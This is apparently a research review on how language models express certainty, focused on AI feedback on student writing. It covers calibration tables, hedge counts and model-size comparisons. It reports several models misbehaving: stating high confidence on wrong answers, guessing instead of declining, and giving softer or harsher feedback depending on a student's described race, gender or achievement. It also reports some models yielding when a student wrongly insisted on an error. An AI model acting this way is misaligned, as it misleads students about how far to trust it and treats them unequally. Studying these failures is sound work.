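- 27% when the prompt told it to answer "I don't know" if it couldn't determine the answer
- 80% when it gave a score from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain)

The 14% excludes responses that only listed the possibilities or repeated the clues. The 80% may be too high because the model gave only a number, and some of the 5s could mean it was certain that the question was open.

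Mazzaccara and colleagues found that the model answered with certainty by default. They isolated features, which are recurring patterns of internal activity, linked to certain or uncertain answers. Switching off the 20 main certainty features changed nothing, because many other features also supported a certain answer. Switching off the 20 main uncertainty features made the model answer with certainty in every case where it had correctly hedged. Amplifying the uncertainty features corrected about 94% of the overconfident answers when confidence was expressed in words, but only 30 of 82 errors in the "I don't know" setting and 1 of 241 in the numerical setting.

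These results come from one small model solving logic puzzles with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. If feedback works similarly, a model may write an unhedged comment just because nothing triggered a hedge, even if it hasn't reached a firm verdict. The results are also a reason to be wary of feedback tools that attach a confidence score to each comment, since the score could be less informative than the wording.

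Larger models use an internal confidence signal when they have the option not to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked GPT-4o 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each, then asked them again with a fifth option to abstain and advice to play it safe. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, up from 64% on the full set. Its token-probability confidence from the first round predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty.

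To test whether confidence caused the decision to abstain, the researchers changed confidence inside Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the largest reduction they tried, and on 7.0% when they raised confidence. They had derived the adjustment partly from how strongly the model tended to abstain, so some effect was likely, but a difference of nearly 60 percentage points is hard to explain unless confidence influences the decision.

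Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. However, it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its correlation with token-probability confidence was only about 0.3 to 0.4. A model can therefore have a usable signal of doubt and still write comments that express none, particularly if the prompt requires a verdict every time.

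### More confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed a model a multiple-choice question with one of its four options given as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They repeated this for all four options, so each model rated right and wrong answers in both positions, including answers it would not have chosen. They measured confidence with P(True), a percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

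All six open models were more confident by every measure when the answer appeared as their own. The same was true on three other sets of questions and for GPT-5.2, a commercial model. The table shows the average increase in percentage points:

| Questions | Models | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | Six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, no options shown | Six open models | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
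| GSM8K (math problems) | Six open models | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Six open models | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

In the main MMLU test, the effect ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B, when it gave percentages, to 46 points for Qwen3 30B, when it chose phrases.

The extra confidence was unwarranted, because moving an answer from one message to another doesn't make it any more likely to be right. Models rated some wrong answers near 0% when they appeared in the user's message but as high as 60% when they appeared in the model's own. Since only one of the four options is correct, a model's confidence in the four should total 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was 135 to 243% for answers from the user and 198 to 315% for the model's own. Models were therefore overconfident in both cases, but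 less so when the answer was presented as the user's, so presenting it that way before asking for a rating improves calibration.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model in effect treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, because it would presumably have given a different one if that had seemed more likely. The experiment doesn't fully isolate this effect because, at least in the percentage version, the question also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", and "your" may account for part of the increase.

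*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city and then chose again, usually after seeing advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first choice was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. It also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its first choice.

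The own-answer effect could matter in feedback when a model solves a problem itself and then compares the student's work with its solution. Suppose a student reaches a different result by an unusual method, and the two results are equally likely to be right. The model is more confident in its own solution because that solution is in its own message rather than the user's, so it would tend to mark the student wrong with too much certainty. If the student asked how sure it was, the model would be rating its own verdict, so the confidence it stated would probably be too high as well.

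Nobody seems to have tested this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not make models choose between competing answers, and they used only questions with a definite answer, so the results may not apply to essays. The effect could even help some students, since a model less confident in a user's answer may be less inclined to praise a wrong one. Confidence in its own work also doesn't guarantee that a model will stand by it. In the truss test, models sometimes gave way when the student insisted that a correct solution was wrong. A direct test would give a model a correct student answer that differs from its own, and vary whether the model's solution appears as its own message or as a classmate's work.

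## How the wording of feedback conveys certainty

Linguists measure how certain a text sounds mainly by counting the words that raise or lower the certainty of its claims. These counts can be used to compare feedback from teachers and language models, but they don't record which claims are hedged, so two comments with the same score can leave a student with very different impressions.

### Counting hedges, boosters and modal verbs

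Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, used the standard method to compare 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics. They searched both sets for 140 expressions that writers use to take a stance, including hedges and boosters. They checked every match by hand because many words have more than one use. For example, "may" is a hedge in "this may be wrong" but not in "you may leave the room". The students used 21.3 hedges and 9.9 boosters per 1,000 words, while GPT-4 used 7.5 and 3.1.

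A simple way to combine the two counts is the certainty ratio, which van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, used to compare relationship advice from language models and Reddit users:

certainty ratio = boosters / (hedges + boosters)

The ratio is 0.32 for the students' essays and 0.29 for GPT-4's. That makes GPT-4 look slightly less certain, although Jiang and Hyland found more unqualified assertions in its essays. The ratio misses these because they contain neither hedges nor boosters.

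Van Nuenen also counted modal verbs that express obligation ("must", "should", "ought", "need to", "have to") and possibility ("could", "might", "may", "would", "can"). The modal ratio is the share of these verbs that express obligation. It measures directiveness more than certainty, since "you must cite a source" makes a demand without indicating how sure the writer is that a source is missing.

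### Wording that opens or closes discussion

Appraisal Theory, which the linguists Martin and White set out in 2005, looks at how a text treats views other than the writer's own. Expansive wording leaves room for them, and contractive wording rejects them or makes them harder to hold. Alshehri (2026), in *Tone, engagement, and positioning in EFL writing feedback*, applied the theory to comments on essays by learners of English as a foreign language (EFL). The main categories, with invented examples, are:

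| Type | Category | What the wording does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansive | Entertain | Presents a claim as one possibility | This paragraph might be too long. |
| Expansive | Attribute | Assigns a claim to someone else | The rubric describes this as weak evidence. |
| Contractive | Disclaim | Denies or counters another view | This is not a counter-argument. |
| Contractive | Proclaim | Puts the writer's weight behind a claim | This demonstrates that you understood the task. |

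A flat statement such as "this paragraph is too long" is neither expansive nor contractive. In the theory, it is monoglossic, or single-voiced, because it doesn't refer to any other view. An analysis that reports only the balance between expansive and contractive wording therefore leaves out flat statements, as the certainty ratio does.

### Two comments coded by hand

Consider two invented comments on the school uniforms essay, each 14 words long:

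- **Comment A:** The survey clearly does not support your thesis. You must find a better source.
- **Comment B:** The survey does not support your thesis. Perhaps you could find a better source.

| Measure | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Boosters | 1 (clearly) | 0 |
| Hedges | 0 | 2 (perhaps, could) |
| Certainty ratio | 1 | 0 |
| Modal ratio | 1 (must) | 0 (could) |
| Contractive wording | 2 (clearly, not) | 1 (not) |
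| Expansive wording | 0 | 2 (perhaps, could) |

"Must" doesn't appear in the last two rows because Alshehri's examples of expansive modal verbs don't include it.

Comment A has the highest possible certainty ratio and comment B the lowest, even though comment B states flatly that the survey doesn't support the thesis and hedges only the advice. If the model is right 70% of the time, the flat wording makes that verdict over-authoritative by 25 percentage points, as in the earlier example.

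If "perhaps" were moved to the verdict, comment B would read "The survey perhaps does not support your thesis. You could find a better source." Its entries in every row of the table would stay the same, but readers take "perhaps" to mean about 48%, so the verdict would sound 22 points too tentative.

Teachers often hedge their advice out of tact. *A Systemic Functional Linguistics Discourse Analysis of Learner-Centered, Generative AI Feedback* (Zapata, Tzirides and colleagues) summarizes earlier research on how they do it. Hyland and Hyland (2001) found that instructors softened criticism with words such as "might", with "I think", and with questions such as "Is there a better way to express this?" Lee (2013) found that "could", "might" and "would" were the most common hedges in 126 feedback reports from British universities, and that they appeared mostly in criticism and suggestions. A teacher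 who is certain that a paragraph fails may still write "you might want to rethink this". Students have to work out whether such a hedge expresses doubt or politeness, and counting hedge words doesn't show which it is.

### Teachers and GPT-4 on the same student texts

Alshehri's study, published in the journal *Ibérica*, is the most direct comparison of how teachers and a language model position themselves in feedback. Thirty experienced teachers and GPT-4 commented on 20 texts about advertising by first-year university students. The teachers wrote 14,923 words in total and GPT-4 wrote 5,070. Both used expansive or contractive wording about 32 times per 1,000 words, but in very different proportions:

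| | Teachers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Contractive instances | 281 (58%) | 42 (26%) |
| Expansive instances | 204 (42%) | 121 (74%) |
| Contractive instances per 1,000 words | 18.8 | 8.3 |
| Expansive instances per 1,000 words | 13.7 | 23.9 |

The examples make it doubtful that GPT-4 claimed less authority than the teachers, although the results suggest this at face value. Nearly all of GPT-4's expansive wording was in the "entertain" category, which covers modal verbs. "Some sentences are overly long and could be split for better clarity" counts as expansive because of "could", but the verdict that the sentences are too long is as unqualified as the one in comment B. The category also includes "will", so a teacher's "Your essay will be fantastic" counts as leaving room for other views. Alshehri acknowledges that other coders might classify "will" differently.

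The teachers' contractive wording wasn't especially authoritative either. Most of it was in the subcategory "counter", which covers words such as "but", "only" and "despite". This subcategory includes mild remarks like "Well written task despite the simple short sentences".

The prompt may also explain part of the gap. Alshehri told GPT-4 to write "sandwich" feedback, with a constructive comment between two positive ones. That structure leaves less room for blunt criticism and favors encouraging predictions about what the essay could become. Alshehri tested only this prompt and one model. The percentages are also less certain than they appear, because software assigned the initial labels and Alshehri alone rechecked a sample of 80%, with those labels visible.

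GPT-4 used fewer hedges than students when asked for persuasive essays, and more expansive wording than teachers when asked for sandwich feedback. The two studies used different measures, but how tentative a model sounds probably depends heavily on what the prompt asks for.

### Corrections and hints

Feedback can also sound authoritative by leaving the student nothing to work out. *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa et al., 2025) distinguishes direct corrections, such as "Change 'eat' to 'ate'", from hints, such as "Change 'eat' to the past tense". Research on language teaching favors hints for errors covered by a general rule, since learners can apply the rule again, and direct corrections for idioms and other one-off cases.

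Coyne and colleagues had GPT-4o write feedback on 197 errors by English learners, using several prompts. Two human writers gave hints for 40.9% of the errors, while GPT-4o gave them for 0 to 3%, even though the prompts encouraged hints and included examples. A version that had to choose and fill in a prewritten template gave hints 39.8% of the time. However, it was supposed to withhold feedback when no template fitted the error, and it did so in only 37% of such cases. In the others it filled in an unsuitable template.

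Except in the template version, GPT-4o's direct style was not over-authoritative in this test. The researchers had given it the location of each error and the right correction. Experienced teachers judged about 97% of the resulting comments factually correct, the same as for the human writers, and rated their overall quality about as highly. A hint can be just as certain as a correction, because "Change 'eat' to the past tense" assumes that the present tense is wrong. The results show that GPT-4o left learners less to do, but not that it was more certain than it should have been. Without the right correction in the prompt, the same direct style would be riskier, since a learner can apply a wrong correction without thinking about the rule.

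### Expert ratings of tone and urgency

*FOXGLOVE* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback from newer models and from teachers on essays by American 12th graders. Fourteen writing instructors and four models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-Next 80B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2) commented on the same 69 argumentative essays under nearly identical instructions. The study left out smaller models because they had trouble following the required format in early tests.

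Two other instructors then rated 105 of the comments without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for comments on specific sentences. The models wrote more than twice as much per comment, so the last column estimates their lead if all comments had been the same length.

| Quality | Instructors | Models | Models' lead at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
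| Accuracy of content | 3.71 | 4.35 | +0.24 |
| Accuracy of location | 4.19 | 4.38 | +0.06 |
| Actionability | 2.21 | 3.61 | +0.42 |
| Clarity | 2.85 | 3.42 | +0.12 |
| Relevance | 3.93 | 4.35 | +0.17 |
| Specificity | 1.96 | 3.80 | +0.45 |
| Tone | 3.35 | 3.17 | −0.03 |

The models scored higher than the instructors on everything except tone, and the difference in tone almost disappeared when the comments were the same length. The difference in tone was larger for comments on whole essays (3.95 for the instructors and 3.20 for the models), although the raters saw only 20 of these.

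The tone ratings measured how encouraging the feedback was, on a scale from "very negative" to "very positive", so they are weak evidence of how authoritative it sounded. The rating guidelines included a reminder that a direct comment isn't necessarily negative.

The instructors used first-person pronouns such as "I" and "we" 12.6 times per 1,000 words, and the models used them 0.3 times. "I lost track of your argument here" presents a problem as one reader's experience, while "the argument is unclear" presents it as a property of the essay. Because the models rarely use the first person, their comments are more likely to take the second form. The instructors also asked more questions, 8.5 per 1,000 words compared with 2.3 for the models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked far more than the other three models. Neither count measures certainty, since "I love this example" also contains an "I",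 and questions can rest on false assumptions.

Liu and colleagues also asked each instructor and model to rank the three most urgent comments on each essay. When two comments covered the same passage and both had a rank, the ranks matched only 38.5% of the time. Random ranks would match about a third of the time. This suggests that experienced readers often differ on what is urgent. It doesn't show that the models were wrong, because the figure includes pairs of instructors and pairs of models. A comment like "The most urgent problem is your thesis statement" would therefore usually deserve a hedge, even if the thesis statement does need work.

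### The same essay from a different student

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, tested whether the wording of feedback on an essay changes with the description of the student who wrote it. It would not change if wording reflected only the reliability of the judgment. They had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) give feedback on 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders. They asked for feedback on each essay several times, changing only a sentence about the student, such as "The student does not meet academic standards in this class." They then looked for words that were significantly more common with one description than with another.

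Feedback to students described as low achievers used "should", "correct", "avoid" and "make sure" more often, while feedback to those described as high achievers used more of "consider", "might" and "potential". For example, GPT-4o's feedback to a low achiever included "Please fix the spelling error in 'loooked'", and Llama 3.3 70B's feedback to a high achiever included "consider expanding on this thought". The 20 words most typical of feedback to low achievers made up about 13% of the relevant vocabulary in that feedback and 6% in feedback to high achievers. They made up 10.6% when the prompt didn't describe the student, so the default style was closer to the style used for low achievers.

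Part of this difference is justified. Low achievers received more comments on spelling and grammar, and a model has good reason to be blunt about a misspelling like "loooked". Whether an argument needs expanding is more debatable, so "might" is appropriate there. Because the word lists combine both kinds of comment, they can't show whether the same criticism sounded more certain when the model thought the student was weak. They do show that the description of the student changed both what the models commented on and how they addressed the student, even though the essay was identical.

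The descriptions also affected praise. Feedback for students described in the prompt as Black used "great", "excellent" and "powerful" more often than feedback for students described as white, and used "should", "unclear" and "evidence" less often. Feedback for girls used "consider", "may" and "love" more often than feedback for boys. Tan and colleagues conclude that several groups received more praise and less substantive criticism. The softer feedback these students received can still be over-authoritative if its praise is unearned.

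The patterns were broadly similar in all four models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but the researchers did not measure how much the models differed. Names that suggested a student's race or gender had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions.

### Hedges that do not mark doubt

Some phrases sound modest without casting doubt on anything in particular. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) calls this performed hesitancy and divides it into two kinds. One mentions complexity without explaining it, as in "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers". The other alludes to a condition or viewpoint without specifying it, as in "From a certain perspective". Bakhshi contrasts these with genuine markers, such as "probably" or "judging by the biopsy results", which indicate how strong a claim is or what it is based on.

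Bakhshi compared 75 argumentative texts by human experts, 75 by nonexperts and 75 by four models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The average number of markers per sentence was:

| | Experts | Nonexperts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed hesitancy | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine markers | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |

The models used performed hesitancy about once every nine sentences, twice as often as either human group. They used genuine markers more than twice as often as performed ones. "Genuine" refers only to the form of a phrase, so "probably", "clearly" and "certainly" all count as genuine however reliable the claim is.

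The models wrote essays, so the rate in feedback could be quite different. The prompt also told them to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks this reduced performed hesitancy, but it could equally have increased it. A language model could do the coding, as in Bakhshi's study, but Bakhshi did not formally check the model's coding against that of human coders.

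Performed hesitancy in feedback might read, "Using evidence is a nuanced matter. The survey does not support your thesis." The first sentence sounds modest but gives the student no reason to doubt the second.

Even an ordinary hedge can be in the wrong place. Suppose a model writes 50 comments on spelling, of which 96% are right, and 50 on reasoning, of which 68% are right. It adds "probably", which readers take as 68%, to half of the 100 comments and leaves the others flat, which readers take as 95%. The differences between the certainty conveyed and the certainty deserved depend on which half it hedges:

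| Comments with "probably" | Spelling comments | Reasoning comments |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 on reasoning | −1 point | 0 points |
| All 50 on spelling | −28 points | +27 points |

Both sets of feedback contain 50 hedges and convey an average certainty of 81.5%, almost exactly the 82% that is warranted. However, students given the second set would doubt sound spelling corrections and trust criticisms of their reasoning, even though almost a third of those criticisms are wrong.

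Van Nuenen's comparison suggests that how much models hedge depends little on how clear a case is. Four low-cost models, including Ministral 8B, gave advice on 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum about relationships. Their certainty ratios ranged from 0.15 to 0.28, against 0.42 for the top-rated human comments. When asked to classify the posts, all four models agreed that 891 described something harmful, such as controlling behavior. Even on these posts, their advice contained nine times as much hedging as the human comments. Reddit users reward blunt advice with votes, so the human comments are not a standard of correctness. But models that use words like "might" and "perhaps" this often, even in cases they have classified as harmful, are probably hedging by default.

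A direct test would record whether each comment on a student's work was right and whether its main claim was hedged. None of the studies of feedback described here recorded both. If feedback resembles the answers to factual questions in *Wrong with Confidence*, about three-quarters of mistaken comments reach students without a hedge.

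## Whether smaller models claim less authority in general tests

A small model can sound less sure than a large one and still be more over-authoritative. Suppose a large model sounds 95% sure of its answers and is right 95% of the time, while a small one sounds 85% sure and is right 75% of the time. The small model overstates its reliability by 10 points, while the large one doesn't overstate its own. To match its accuracy, the small model would have to sound 75% sure, which is 20 points less sure than the large one.

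In tests outside education, small models rarely make an adjustment that large. Most state about as much confidence as larger models but get more answers wrong, which makes them more over-authoritative. A model's size is a much poorer guide to whether it guesses when it doesn't know something or drops a claim when a user objects.

### Stated confidence within model families

The cleanest comparison comes from *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026), which tested eleven post-trained models from three families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. It asked the models to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter and a confidence score out of 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, which includes wrong answers based on common misconceptions.

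| Model | Science: accuracy | Science: ECE | Misconceptions: accuracy | Misconceptions: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.50 | 22.4% | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.21 | 42.9% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.23 | 59.0% | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.04 | 69.2% | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.02 | 78.5% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.55 | 24.8% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.24 | 41.6% | 0.43 |
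| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.16 | 50.7% | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.69 | 23.7% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.22 | 41.2% | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.07 | 67.1% | 0.26 |

Each model's median confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets. Larger models were about as confident as smaller ones, but they were better calibrated because their higher accuracy was closer to their confidence.

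The smallest and largest Qwen models resemble the pair in the opening example. On the science questions, the smallest model had an ECE of 0.50 and the largest had an ECE of 0.02. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE, so the smallest model's confidence averaged at most 83% and the largest model's at least 89%. The smallest model was less assertive but much worse calibrated.

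The right answer originally came first in all 817 misconception questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before running the test, which lowered that strategy's score to about 25%. Otherwise, a weak model that tended to choose the first option could have looked both accurate and well calibrated.

Comparisons that include commercial models are harder to interpret, because companies often keep the models' sizes secret. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 frontier models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable, and calculated a Brier score for each model (lower is better). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, level with Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper and presumably smaller model from the same company, scored 0.367. A model that claimed to be 100% sure of every answer and got 37% of them wrong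 would score about the same. Stating the odds of a random guess every time would have scored 0.1875. The most accurate model in the test was not the best calibrated, so greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration, even among leading models.

### Difficult questions

Small models overclaim most on questions they find hard. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply prompted for a percentage. Gemma 3 4B did so on 97.7% of the questions in a trivia set and answered 57.2% of the set correctly. The same research program also classified the confidence scores of seven frontier models as invalid, so the problem isn't unique to small models.

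Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared stated confidence with token-probability confidence in five small models. Their hardest test was MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The last column shows how much worse the calibration of stated confidence was:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of token probabilities | ECE of stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
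| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 | 0.358 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 | 0.416 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 | 0.540 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 | 0.582 |

Stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy. Gemma's stated confidence was the furthest from its accuracy, and it has the smallest difference in the last column only because its token probabilities were also badly calibrated. Llama's token probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so they gave a reasonable indication of uncertainty that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

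On four easier sets of questions, the difference was usually close to zero or negative, and its direction varied between models. The overclaiming on MMLU-Pro therefore appears when a model is unsure but states high confidence anyway, and isn't a fixed trait of these models. The audit included no large models, so it can't show whether they would have done better on questions that were equally hard for them.

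Some evidence suggests that larger models overstate their confidence less than smaller ones on easy questions. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes work by Wen and colleagues, who found that smaller models were overconfident throughout, while larger ones were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of underconfidence from a task where an estimate counted as right if it fell within 20 years of the truth. Models stated 80.5% confidence in these estimates, but 92.0% were right.

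*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) found a similar contrast when it tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated their performance, while GPT-4o's estimates were more accurate.

### Does confidence rise with capability?

Some researchers have reported the opposite pattern, in which more capable models express more confidence. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, attribute this finding to Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. The original figures don't support it. Sun and colleagues generated 10,000 reasoning questions from facts in Wikidata, so that models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training:

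| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 points |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |

Four of the five models stated 94 or 95% confidence, although their accuracy ranged from 35% to 73%. People who answered some of the same questions estimated that they were right 70% of the time and were actually right 66% of the time, so overconfidence on these questions wasn't inevitable.

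Of the small models, Llama 3.1 8B comes closest to claiming less authority. It was as accurate as GPT-4o but stated 8 points less confidence, which left it less overconfident than GPT-4o and about level with o1. Small size doesn't explain the lower confidence, because the 3-billion-parameter Llama was as confident as GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B was also badly overconfident on Shen's misconception questions.

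Sun and colleagues found that the more accurate models' reliability fell steeply when their stated confidence dropped even a little. The study's trend lines imply that when GPT-4o said it was 90% sure, it was right about 54% of the time, compared with about 68% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most people would find "90%" from GPT-4o reassuring, although a reader who knew these figures could treat it as a warning.

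### Larger models with worse calibration

Some large models are more overconfident than smaller ones from the same family. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) describes a test in which models rated climate scientists' confidence in statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports as low, medium, high or very high. Llama 3 70B overestimated the scientists' confidence by 0.44 of a level on average, and the 8-billion-parameter version did much better. Gemma 2B also did slightly better than Gemma 7B. This task is closer to feedback than trivia is, because the model has to judge how much certainty a written claim deserves. However, it measures how a model rates other people's certainty, not how confident it is in its own answers.

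Evidence from token probabilities is also mixed. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters to classify pairs of sentences, for example by whether two questions mean the same thing. All three were 85 to 92% accurate, but the two smaller models had confidence of about 99%, while the largest was underconfident. Across both tasks and two other model families, they found no consistent relationship between size and calibration. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), however, the largest models were the best calibrated. But models from the newer Gemma 3 family were less accurate and worse calibrated than the original Gemma models, so a model's generation can matter as well as its size.

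Post-training can change a model's calibration, and therefore how much it overclaims, as much as a large difference in size can. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of one model's percentage scores from 0.35 to 0.65 without changing its number of parameters. In Shen's science test, the difference between the Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters was similar, with the larger model's ECE lower by 0.31.

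### Knowing which answers to doubt

A small model's overconfidence would matter less if its confidence at least fell when it was wrong, because a teacher could learn that "80%" from this model usually means a wrong answer. In Shen's test, this rarely happened. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters had an AUROC of about 0.5, so their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The best of the larger models reached only 0.63 to 0.66. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying its wrong answers.

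*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) is more optimistic. It compared five model configurations on three sets of questions, using nine ways of turning a model's evaluation of its own answers into a confidence score. Larger models were more accurate, but the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well for small models as for large ones. The two studies probably differ because Shen asked for the answer and the confidence number together, in one fixed format, while this study tried several ways of having the model evaluate itself. If so, small models have usable information about whether their answers are right, but a plain request for a percentage doesn't bring it out.

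Larger models may also express finer degrees of doubt. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, gave more varied confidence scores than their smaller versions. Only 61.1% of the large models' scores were multiples of 5. Their confidence was also more closely related to accuracy.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

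Models can avoid overclaiming by saying that they don't know. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families and suggested that this was becoming less common. The early, smaller models often avoided the question or gave an irrelevant reply. The later ones avoided fewer questions, and many of their additional answers were plausible but wrong. The later models were usually larger but had also had more post-training, so the trend can't be attributed to size alone. None of those models is current, and developers have since had time to train models to decline to answer.

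The testing company Artificial Analysis now measures guessing directly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a set of factual questions that models must answer from memory, without search tools. One of the measures is what the company calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

This measure is how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question correctly. The benchmark's overall index subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining, so unlike on most tests, a model scores higher by declining than by answering wrongly.

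In late 2026, leading models differed enormously. The table shows figures that Artificial Analysis published in October and November:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These differences don't follow from how much the models know. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the number of questions it answered correctly, yet it guessed on most of the others. The figures show that developers can build very capable models that seldom guess, but they can't isolate the effect of size, because all four are large commercial models with unpublished parameter counts.

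Older results suggest that small models can also refrain from guessing. Claude 4.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's smallest model, had one of the three lowest hallucination rates, 25%, in an early-2026 version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The test has changed since then, so that figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table. When the test launched in November 2025, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. It has 3 trillion parameters, according to Elon Musk, the head of its developer, xAI. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Anthropic's models led the overall index because they guessed less. Size may therefore help a model know more without affecting how willing it is to guess.

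A model with a low hallucination rate can still give untrustworthy answers. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a large model answers 80 correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 20, which makes about 12 wrong answers. A small model answers 20 correctly and guesses on 11% of the other 80, which makes about 9. About 13% of the answers the large model gives are therefore wrong, compared with 31% of the small model's. Although the small model responds that it doesn't know far more often, it would still have to hedge the answers it gives more than the large one.

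### Keeping or dropping a claim when a user objects

Alnasser and colleagues studied how models respond when someone disputes their answers. They focused on epistemic authority, meaning a model's claim to knowledge, competence or the right to advise. They wrote 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history, some asking for facts and others for explanations or advice. They put these questions to fourteen models and challenged each answer with several scripted objections.

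There were six types of objection. Some disputed the claim ("That's completely false") or the evidence for it. Others questioned the model's competence, appealed to established knowledge, denied that the model had any right to advise, or accused it of causing harm. Each came in a mild, a medium and a strong version. This produced 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies, which a language model coded on four layers:

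| Layer | What it records | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Claim outcome | What happens to the original claim | Maintained 65.0%, modified 18.4%, abandoned 15.1%, replaced 1.5% |
| Authority positioning | Who has the authority to settle the matter | The model 75.0%; an outside expert or source, or the user, in the rest |
| Social strategy | How the reply handles the disagreement | Validates the user 85.1%, pushes back 2.3%, otherwise neutral |
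| Evidential support | What backs up the reply | Reasoning 55.9%, a named source 12.0%; bare assertion or a vague appeal to authority in the rest |

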